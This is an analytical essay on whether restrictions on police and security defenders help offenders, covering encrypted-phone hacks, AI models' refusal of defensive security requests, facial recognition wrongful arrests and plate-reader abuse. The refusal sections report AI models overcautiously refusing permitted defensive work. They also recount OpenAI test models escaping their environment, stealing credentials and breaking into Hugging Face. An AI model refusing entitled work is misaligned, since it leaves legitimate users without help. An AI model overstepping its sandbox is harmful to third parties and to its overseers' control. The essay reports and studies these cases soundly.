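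In a 2023 lecture, *DG NCA Graeme Biggar delivers RUSI's 4th Annual Security Lecture*, Biggar explained that the messages were so useful because the dealers thought they were anonymous and spoke freely. Police repeated the success with another encrypted service, Sky ECC, and the FBI and Australian police ran a service of their own, called Anom. These operations had led to more than 3,000 arrests in Britain by the time of the lecture.

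The dealers did not have to get approval, run a tender or assess anyone's privacy before buying some of the most secure phones available. But so many of them relied on the same supplier that police only had to break one system to read messages from thousands of users. Although the police had to produce evidence that courts would accept, they succeeded through technical skill and cooperation between countries, neither of which depends on having fewer rules than the other side.

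Police chose to publicize their success against EncroChat, and one case can't show how often defenders win. The operation also depended on laws that let police break into a private network. A country that banned such operations outright would not have obtained the messages, and the ban would have helped offenders. The case shows that police under strict conditions can beat offenders who face none, provided the conditions leave police a lawful way to act.

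The convictions did not end the drug trade either. The National Crime Agency judged that the threat from drugs grew again in 2025, with cocaine cheaper than the year before. New dealers may have replaced many of those who went to prison.

### What offenders know about police tools

The effect of a ban depends partly on what offenders know, because a tool can't deter people who don't know about it. No published study seems to have asked offenders which AI tools their local police use, or whether they would notice a ban, so the available evidence is indirect.

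Even professional criminals can badly misjudge the risk when police keep a method secret. EncroChat's customers had more reason than most people to know what police could do, yet they paid for special phones that they wrongly believed would protect them.

Offenders seem better informed where a defense gives them immediate feedback. A fraudster whose payment fails or whose fake account disappears finds out within minutes and can try something else. One community on Dread discusses which actions set off banks' fraud checks, and another discusses avoiding detection in general. Sundriyal and colleagues left out the second because it covers every kind of darknet activity. People who run social media bots advise each other to add random delays so the accounts look human.

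People smugglers have also responded to police action they could see. After police disrupted launches on French beaches, smugglers began inflating boats on canals and rivers and picking up passengers along the coast. When police seized more boats and engines, smugglers put more people into each boat, an average of 62 in 2025, up from 53 the year before. The number of boats reaching Britain fell by 3 percent, but the number of people arriving rose by 13 percent.

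Offenders don't notice when police search a photo database. A burglar whom police identify that way may find out about the search in court, if at all, and burglars who are never caught don't find out.

Police therefore have to weigh how much to reveal about their tools. A secret tool can catch people who would have avoided a known one, as the EncroChat hack did, but it can't deter anyone. Publicity may deter some offenders but teach others how to avoid the tool. The National Crime Agency thinks it almost certain that over the next five years offenders will favor technologies that lower their perceived risk of detection. Some forum users have pointed out that police could watch what people type into commercial chatbots. If that worry pushes offenders toward open models on their own computers, they will be harder to monitor but will also have to use weaker tools.

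## AI models that refuse requests from security teams

Defenders and attackers often ask AI models the same questions. An analyst who finds a strange program on a company server may ask how such programs survive a restart, and so may someone who wants to write one. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which could be a routine check or the first step of a break-in.

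Refusals by AI models are the strongest support for the claim that restrictions on defenders help attackers. A model that refuses to discuss attack code slows a security analyst down, while an intruder can switch to a model with fewer limits. The analyst can switch too, but may first need an employer's permission or a computer powerful enough to run a model privately.

Refusals are also easier to study than most restrictions because they leave a written record that researchers can count. By contrast, nobody records the facial recognition searches that detectives would have run without a ban.

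### The student competition

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests to AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the students had permission to do the work they asked about. The answers came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers, most of whom work for the AI company Scale AI, counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined, deflected the question or gave only vague advice.

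| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Stating authorization | 21.8% |
| Not stating authorization | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

"Attack vocabulary" meant any of 11 words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Claude refused most often, at 19.5 percent, and Llama least, at 6.6 percent.

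The models refused almost twice as often when students said they were on the defending team or taking part in an authorized contest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such statements because attackers make them too. That distrust could be reasonable, since anyone can claim to be authorized. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders send 900 of 1,000 requests and mention their authorization in 5 percent of them, while attackers send the other 100 and claim authorization in half. The claim then appears in 45 honest requests and 50 dishonest ones, so more than half of the requests that include it come from attackers, who send only a tenth of all requests.

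### Problems with the count

The researchers used software that searched each answer for set phrases. Some, such as "I can't help", clearly signal a refusal, but others, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", are normal in a helpful answer. If a model told a student to delete a potentially malicious file, the software would have counted that as a refusal. Phrases of the second kind probably come up most in answers about malware and about closing weak points in a system, so the refusal rates for those two tasks may be too high.

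Three of the researchers also read 200 of the answers, half of which the software had flagged as refusals. They judged only 35 percent to be refusals and agreed with the software on 80 percent of the answers, so 65 of the 100 flagged answers were real refusals, as were 5 of the 100 unflagged ones. At the same error rates, about 189 of the 291 flagged answers in the whole competition and 105 of the 2,099 unflagged ones would be refusals, or 294 in total. The overall rate of 12 percent would then be about right, rather than the upper limit that Campbell and colleagues took their published rates to be. But the software would have mislabeled many individual answers, which makes comparisons between tasks unreliable.

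Some of the most striking results also rest on very few requests. Judging from the published percentages, about 118 requests contained attack vocabulary, and models refused about 36 of them. The other 255 refusals were of requests with none of the 11 attack words. Models refused half of the requests that had both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorization, the highest rate in the study, but that was only about five refusals out of about ten requests.

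Campbell and colleagues thought the models were reacting to more than individual words. They converted each request into numbers that represent its meaning and trained a program to predict refusals from them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.827, while one that used only attack vocabulary and authorization scored 0.572. The models seem to have refused requests that were close in meaning to harmful ones, which is harder to fix than a list of forbidden words.

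The study describes the requests without attack vocabulary as equivalent in meaning to those with it, but that group included every other request, even those for log analysis, which the models never refused. A request containing the word "exploit" is more likely to be about an exploit, so the gap between the refusal rates of 30.5 and 11.2 percent may partly reflect what the students asked for, not only how they worded it.

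The closest thing to a matched test was on authorization. When the researchers removed the statement of authorization from requests that a model had refused, the refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. But they don't report resubmitting the requests unchanged. A model's answers can vary, so some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

Not every refusal was clearly a mistake. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. That was legitimate in the contest, but an intruder would want the same program.

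The study provides no evidence that refusals helped the attackers win. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they reported no result. Students who got a refusal could ask again, try another model or search the web, so a refusal might have delayed them by only a minute, but it might also have lost their team a whole server. The organizers could run a randomized trial in which half the teams get a model with its usual safeguards and the other half get a version for vetted defenders, then compare their scores.

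The study also collected data only from defenders, not attackers. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for general readers, the lead author wrote that attackers "face no equivalent constraints", but criminals on forums also complain about the safeguards in commercial models.

### Refusals by 2026 models

The three models in the competition study date from 2024, and companies have since changed how they block requests. Many newer models have classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop it if it looks dangerous. No published study seems to have repeated the competition test on 2026 models, but the companies and one independent tester have released some figures.

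OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as writing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. One request was for a program that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies.

| Model and type of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, vetted defenders | 2.0% |
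| GPT-5.5-Cyber, vetted specialists | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, vetted specialists | 95.0% |

These figures are not comparable to the competition's 12.2 percent, because OpenAI chose requests that look like attacks and most of the students' requests did not. But they show that a professional hired to test a company's defenses would get almost no help with this work from the public model. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier model for specialists, failed to complete more than 40 percent of the requests, and researchers complained.

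A small test had similar results. The blogger raesene, in *Pentest Tests*, gave several models six penetration-testing scenarios, in which a tester tries to break into a system. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 in all six, and Claude Fable 5 refused all six.

OpenAI and Anthropic have said that their restrictions can affect legitimate users, but neither has published how often their models refuse ordinary defensive work. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that they can hinder harmless users. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. The problem may therefore have grown for defenders since 2024.

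Anthropic has published the clearest description of what it tries to block. It sorts security work into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which its classifiers should always block.
- High-risk uses that also have a legitimate purpose, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which it blocks for the public until it can better identify trustworthy users.
- Low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. It allows many of these but still blocks a large fraction.
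- Benign uses, including log analysis, incident response and working out what a piece of malware does, which it does not intend to block.

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. A request must look clearly safe to get through, so fewer dangerous ones slip past. Anthropic calls this the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The company therefore accepted that it would refuse some legitimate defenders.

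A simple refusal rate also misses answers that are only partly helpful. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology questions and found that nine often hedged but still helped when a question could serve good or bad purposes. A security analyst could get the same kind of partial answer.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A real intrusion tested these limits in July 2026. An AI agent used a malicious dataset to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agent stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of the company's computers over a weekend.

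Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company responded to a break-in that its own AI system had noticed by connecting several unusual signals. To reconstruct what had happened, responders wanted an AI model to read a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading models over the internet, but these blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on Hugging Face's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

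*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The work was incident response and log analysis, both of which Anthropic lists as benign, so the refusals were mistakes by its own standards. On July 1, eight days before the attack began, Anthropic had made Fable 5 available again with a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often.

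The case soon became part of a political argument. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, as saying that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security." He said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, argued that attackers don't respect safeguards, that defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models would spread them fastest.

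Hugging Face itself was more cautious, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident. It reported no delay from switching to a local model, and did not suggest that the refusals had let the intruder do more damage. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

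OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left out the classifiers that normally block risky activity. The models broke out of their test environment and went looking for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. The attacking models did refuse less than the defenders' tool, as the claim supposes, but only because OpenAI was testing its own product. The episode is good evidence that refusals can block legitimate work in an emergency, but weak evidence about what tools criminals can get.

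### Cisco Talos and the cost of switching

Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, used this case to argue more broadly that refusals take time from defenders, which it calls the "safety penalty". Attackers can avoid the penalty by choosing a model that refuses less, it argues, while most security teams rely on a few American providers whose policies can change without warning. Talos wrote that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face did not report a delay.

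Talos is more convincing when it argues that other companies would struggle more than Hugging Face, which works with open models every day. A hospital or a small bank would find it much harder to switch models in the middle of an attack. Talos suggests several ways to prepare. A company could run a model on its own hardware, which is expensive and requires specialists. It could rent computing power from a provider that adds no refusals of its own. It could keep using a leading model and automatically send refused requests to a backup. Companies in the same industry could also pay for a shared model, though they would have to agree on the rules and might all need it at once.

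Part of Talos's argument weakens the claim that refusals give attackers a lasting advantage. Talos thinks open models have closed most of the gap with the leading commercial ones. If so, defenders can use open models too, and refusals mainly make them spend time and money switching. If open models are still much worse, defenders lose more when a leading model refuses, but so do attackers who have to fall back on open models.

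Attackers still have one advantage, because they choose when to attack and can pick their tools beforehand. Defenders who have not prepared may discover during an attack that their AI model refuses their requests. This disadvantage is largest for companies that never test their AI tools on real attack data. Those companies would benefit most from Talos's simplest advice, which is to record how often a model refuses. Talos published no refusal rates of its own, so how much refusals hinder a typical security team remains unknown.

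### Trusted access and models in two versions

AI companies have responded mainly with trusted access, giving vetted users abilities that they withhold from the public. Authorization then depends on the company's check of the account owner rather than on the text of a request, where anyone can lie.

OpenAI has two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the outside filters from OpenAI's general models and is meant for most defenders, including those who analyze malware or respond to break-ins. Red offers specially trained models to people who write exploits or test defenses. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires a legal statement. Since September 2026, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in.

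Security teams need a second level for advanced requests because GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0 percent of them with Blue, hardly more than the public version did. Removing the filters made little difference because the model itself still refused. OpenAI published no completion rate for the everyday work that Blue is meant to support, which would be more useful to most security teams.

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for vetted organizations. This arrangement began in April 2026, when Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave an early version of Mythos to a small group of organizations that secure widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the purpose was to give defenders time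 to find and fix flaws before similar models became public or reached attackers. OpenAI gives much the same reason for Daybreak.

The two versions have since become more alike in some respects. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, although its classifiers still block some harmless work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply for advanced abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as on recent versions of Mythos. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as the same model.

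Vetting takes time, however, which a security team may not have during an incident. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program only after the break-in. Companies can avoid this delay by applying before they need help, but small organizations may not know the programs exist. Vetted accounts are also attractive to thieves, so OpenAI requires the physical keys.

Another option is to give defenders a model's findings without direct access to the model. Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code, gives customers a list of flaws and suggested fixes from Mythos 5, but they cannot instruct Mythos to write an attack. This suits routine scanning but is less useful to somebody investigating a break-in, who doesn't know in advance what to ask.

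*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes judging requests by their content rather than by who sends them. The framework scores how much an answer would contribute to an attack and how much harm could follow, then weighs these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help. Technical complexity affects both sides of the comparison. Under this approach, a model should help someone read an attack log, because defenders ask for that constantly and it does little for an attacker. The approach works less well for exploit code, which is valuable to both attackers and defenders.

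After Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government responded on June 12, 2026, with export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the defenders in Project Glasswing. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

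Anthropic tested weaker public models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and these models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, attackers could already get the ability that worried the government, while the controls denied defenders much stronger tools for about two weeks. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm this caused.

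### Finding flaws and fixing them

The race between attackers and defenders depends on more than access to a model, because defenders must also fix the flaws they find. Project Glasswing is the best test so far of what happens when defenders get a powerful model first.

Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. Help Net Security reported in May 2026 that the scans had identified 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic and six independent security firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed more than 90 percent.

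Fixes came much more slowly. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a broader count of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, or about 6 percent.

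Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so early figures were bound to be low. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true share fixed is probably higher than 6 percent.

Later data have not settled the matter. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months and found many discrepancies, and the ledger still covered only a small fraction of the findings. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a fix, and called Anthropic's refusal to release the details "a big problem".

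Companies that own their code can work much faster. According to Techzine, businesses used Claude Security to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while the tool ran on Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. The two counts may include flaws of very different severity, but the gap suggests that staff and money matter more than the model's strength. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and a model that finds more flaws gives them more work. Anthropic seems to agree, since its new $35 million fund pays for AI use by groups that help maintainers fix and secure their software.

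The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's view that finding flaws had become easy compared with fixing them. If so, a model's refusal to look for more flaws does most maintainers little harm, because they already have more reports than they can handle. It would hinder an attacker more, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw and doesn't have to repair anything. The backlog is therefore a reason to let defenders use a strong model before others can, with a longer head start than Glasswing's few months.

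Attackers exploit only a small share of software flaws. If that share were, hypothetically, 2 percent, a security team with 1,000 reported flaws would need to know which 20 attackers will use. The team can investigate by trying to write an exploit for each serious flaw, but the public version of Fable is designed to refuse such requests. Anthropic announced in August that vetted defenders would get help from Mythos-class models with sorting and confirming flaws. For teams outside those programs, refusals may do the most harm at this step, because they make it harder to decide what to fix first.

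## What the restrictions are meant to prevent

Anthropic blocks some harmless security requests to let fewer dangerous ones through. Rules on police tools involve a similar tradeoff, but the claim that they help criminals leaves out the harm the rules may prevent. The evidence of that harm comes mostly from lawsuits, newspaper investigations and polls. A lawsuit can show in detail how something went wrong, but not how often that happens.

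### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a shoplifter took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Detroit police sent a blurry still from the store's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. Williams, whom the ACLU later represented, was not the man in the video and had been nowhere near the store.

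Detectives then put Williams's photo in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor for Shinola. The contractor, who had not been in the store that day and knew the thief only from the same poor video, picked Williams. A detective applied for an arrest warrant and left out facts that would have made the magistrate doubt both the match and the lineup. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours.

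The lineup mostly repeated the evidence from the software's match, though it looked like separate evidence. The software looks for faces that resemble the picture, so an innocent person it picks will probably look like the thief to a human too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software's match is right 30 percent of the time and that a witness picks the right man 80 percent of the time. If an innocent man looks no more like the thief than the other five people in the lineup, the witness picks him one time in six. A pick then raises the chance that police have the right man from 30 to 67 percent. If the innocent man is a close lookalike whom the witness picks 60 percent of the time, a pick raises it only to 36 percent.

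Detroit police told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that only general policies on technology and arrests had guided officers at the time of the 2020 arrest. But BridgeDetroit dates the city's first facial recognition policy to 2019. That policy treated a match as a lead and said it could never be the sole basis for an arrest. It did not prevent the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023. A ban on arrests based on a match alone still allows an arrest based on a match and a lineup.

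The June 2024 settlement closed that gap. The city's new rules, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), require further evidence, such as phone data or DNA, even when a witness has picked the person the software suggested. Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a match. Their report must list anything in the picture that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light, and must warn that every match is false if the suspect's photo isn't in the database. Only someone who saw the crime may view a photo lineup. Police may use the software only to find suspects in violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, so a detective could not use it to investigate stolen watches today.

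The city paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and admitted no liability. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and the city may not weaken the new protections.

The police also had to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. They have finished the audit but did not give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. The full audit would be strong evidence of how often these matches lead to unsupported arrests.

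### Fifteen known cases

Williams was the first American publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false match. By June 2026 there were 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match* (2026). More cases have come to light since about then, and it is unclear whether the 15 include all of them. StateScoop, a news site about government technology, reported that a North Carolina man had spent nearly three months in jail for a car theft he did not commit. In September, a woman sued over her arrest, alleging that North Dakota police had treated a match as sufficient grounds, as McConvey (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail*. Another woman lost her job because of her arrest and was still trying to recover five years later, according to the ACLU of Georgia's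 *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*.

The true number is probably higher. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told ABC News that people charged after a match and a lineup often face strong pressure to plead guilty, and a guilty plea hides the mistake. Some defendants may never learn that police used the software. The ACLU of Wisconsin obtained records of 16 cases that Milwaukee police had chosen to show its value, and the police reports in a handful of them did not mention the tool. Written rules don't guarantee careful work. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers ignoring their departments' rules and arresting the software's top match without investigating first. Guariglia's employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation,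 wants police use of the technology banned outright.

The national rate of wrongful arrests per search is unknown because nobody knows how many searches American police run, but Detroit's figures allow a rough guess. Its police ran 115 searches in 2020 and 100 in 2023, and three of the known wrongful arrests happened there. If they averaged 100 searches a year from 2017 to 2023, they made one known wrongful arrest for every 230 or so searches. If searches returned possible matches as often as in 2020, those 230 would have produced about 140. We can't tell whether the searches did enough good to justify the wrongful arrests, because the department did not record how many possible matches led to the right person.

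How much harm the restrictions prevent also depends on what detectives would have done without facial recognition. Eyewitnesses and informants send police after innocent people too, and no study has compared their error rate with the software's.

Almost all the people in the known cases are Black, as Amanda Merkwae of the ACLU of Wisconsin pointed out. Part of the reason is whom police search for, though critics attribute this to software that makes more mistakes with darker skin. In Detroit in 2020, all but four of the 115 unidentified people police searched for were Black, so even a program that was equally accurate for everyone would have made nearly all its mistakes there about Black people.

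### Why the offender stays free

A wrongful arrest harms the person arrested, and people usually weigh that harm against the crimes the tool solves. But a wrongful arrest is also a failure to catch an offender. The case of Robert Dillon, the Florida crab fisherman whose lawsuit brought the count to 15, shows how this happens.

Police were looking for a man who had been at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, and the software suggested Dillon. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, the suspect was a "regular" there, while Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the city. A search of license plate data did not find his car near the restaurant. The lawsuit alleges that police left all of this out of the warrant application.

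Restaurant staff can often name a regular, or at least call the police when he next comes in. If the lawsuit's account is right, detectives dropped a good lead to the real suspect for a bad one. If a rule had required them to find independent evidence before arresting Dillon, they would have gone back to the restaurant. That would have taken some time, but they might have caught the man they wanted.

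The delay matters because shops record over old footage and witnesses forget, though the clearance rate doesn't reflect the lost evidence. In Becker's model, wrongful arrests also weaken deterrence, which depends on how much more risk people run by offending than by not offending. But 15 known cases nationwide are far too few to affect that difference, so the practical harm is to the individual investigations.

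### Officers who misuse plate readers

By August 2026, authorities had accused or charged at least 50 American officers over misuse of license plate readers, according to a Washington Post investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026). In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. One police chief in Georgia looked up his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. It was hard for her to report him to the department because he ran it. A judge refused her a restraining order because she could not prove continuing abuse, and she could not get the records that would have shown it.

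An officer who uses a police tool to stalk someone is committing a crime. The slogan about rules assumes that the people who obey them and the people who commit crimes are separate groups, but restrictions on police also apply to officers who would misuse their tools in this way.

Flock Safety, the company behind 46 of the 50 cases, has 140,000 active users, or about one known abuser in 3,000. That counts only those who were caught. City Journal cites a 2013 audit in which Minnesota's legislative auditor found that more than half of the state's 11,000 users of a law enforcement database had made queries suggestive of misuse. A suspicious query is not proven abuse, and that database held driver's license records instead of plate readings, but the large difference between the two rates suggests that many abusers may go uncaught.

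The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 279 incidents. This count isn't comparable to the Post's 50 because it also includes mistakes, such as when Kentucky police came with guns drawn to the home of a couple whose truck a camera had misidentified. The list is growing partly because more people are looking for incidents. A large share of the entries date from August and September 2026, when the Post's investigation came out, and reporters' inquiries exposed several of them.

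Agencies are supposed to catch misuse by checking a log in which officers give a reason for each search. In practice the reasons are often useless:

- In one Missouri city, 85 percent of searches had a one-word explanation, and fewer than 3 percent were linked to a criminal case.
- In Norfolk, Virginia, the entries "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed.
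- In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse. They accuse the detective of running 20 improper searches and logging each as "test" or "training".

Mourtgos and Adams, whose study credits fixed license plate readers with an 11 percent fall in car theft, concluded in City Journal that someone outside the police should check how the readers are used, because a chief who abuses the system won't report himself and a company that lives on subscriptions has little reason to embarrass its customers. They point to the FBI, which has for decades audited the agencies that use its databases and can cut them off. Outside audits of plate readers have also found problems that agencies missed. California's state auditor reported in 2020 that none of the four agencies it examined had ever audited a search, and an Illinois audit in 2025 found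 agencies sharing plate data with federal immigration agents, which state law forbids.

Flock changed its rules after the Post's investigation. According to City Journal's *Police Tech's PR Problem* (2026), every department must now use software that flags suspicious searches and locks out the user, and officers must enter a case code before they search, except in emergencies. Flock also cut the default storage period to seven days. Andrew Wheeler, a data scientist who works with police departments, objects to the shorter period because deleting old readings can hamper a long homicide investigation but won't stop an officer who looks up his ex every night. He would instead keep the data longer and require a warrant to search a car's past movements, which would target the abuse much more precisely while still allowing immediate alerts about stolen cars.

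### Trust and calls to the police

Nobody seems to have measured whether police use of facial recognition or license plate readers reduces trust enough that people report fewer crimes. The closest research is about police violence, and its best-known result is disputed.

*Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) estimates that after the press reported that police officers had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, Milwaukee residents made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have, with the largest drop in Black neighborhoods. The estimate comes from an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the weeks before an event and another to the weeks after it, then measures the break between them.

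In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020), Zoorob reanalyzed the data and found that the result depended on one unusual week, the last in the data, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the story had no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violent crime. Zoorob also found no fall in calls when using methods that rely less on weeks far from the story.

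One week can matter that much because points at the ends of a trend line affect its slope more than points in the middle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city gets exactly 1,000 calls every week before and after a story, except for 2,000 in the 47th week after it. That last week tilts a straight line fitted to the 47 weeks upward, which lowers the line's starting point to about 960. The analysis would then report a 4 percent drop in calls right after the story, although calls had not changed.

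In their reply to Zoorob, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) accepted that the outlier needed scrutiny. They also pointed out that the story appeared in February and that crime in a cold city normally rises in spring, so steady calls over those months could conceal a fall in people's willingness to report. That is a fair point, but it makes the finding depend on how well a model predicts the number of calls there would have been that spring without the story.

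Ang and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Police Violence Reduces Civilian Cooperation and Engagement with Law Enforcement* (2021). They divided the number of emergency calls by the number of gunshots that ShotSpotter microphones detected, so that a change in crime would not look like a change in reporting. In eight large American cities, the ratio dropped sharply right after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. It fell in white neighborhoods as well as others and stayed low for several months, and the officer's conviction did little to reverse the drop.

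The microphones sometimes mistake fireworks for gunfire, which weakens the measure because fireworks are common in early summer. But the number of calls also fell, and that doesn't depend on the microphones. The study is good evidence that a shocking act by police can make people stop calling them, at least for a while.

It is much weaker evidence about surveillance, because a camera on a pole is less shocking than a killing on video, and most people pass one without a thought. The effect could be large among people who have reason to fear a particular use, such as immigrants where police share plate data with federal agents, and close to zero for everyone else. A citywide average would miss the effect.

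### What Londoners told pollsters

In the speech in which he claimed 80 percent support for live facial recognition, Rowley also said that about 85 percent of Londoners supported police drones and 64 percent agreed that police should make greater use of AI to process information quickly. He cited polling by the Police Foundation, a British research charity and his partner for the event, in which about four in five supported new technology that finds missed opportunities in scattered police data. He also said Londoners were more than twice as likely to worry that police would fail to connect the evidence as to worry that police would use AI to do it.

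These figures are good evidence that most Londoners don't want police to give up technology. They show little about what Londoners think of rules, because hardly anybody opposes finding missed opportunities. A choice between catching criminals with AI and failing to catch them also leaves out catching them with AI under supervision. Rowley quoted no question about whether support would change if police had no independent oversight, or if they kept images of people who weren't on a watchlist. The nearest thing to conditional support in the speech was his remark that police agree with Londoners that AI should support decisions, not make them.

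A better survey would describe the same camera to everyone but randomly vary the rules that come with it, then compare support between the groups. If safeguards raised support from, say, 60 to 80 percent, a police chief would have a strong practical reason to ask for them.

### Milwaukee's ban

City Journal, which favors police technology, argues that strong safeguards prevent abuse and also keep police from eventually losing the technology, because police have only the tools the public allows. Milwaukee is a useful test of this argument, because its police department lost facial recognition within a day of a public dispute over the rules for using it.

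The Milwaukee police had no facial recognition software of their own. For two or three years they had asked neighboring agencies to run searches, and the ACLU eventually learned of 18 investigations that used them. In April 2025 the police proposed giving a company called Biometrica 2.5 million booking photos in exchange for its software. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) traces the opposition that followed.

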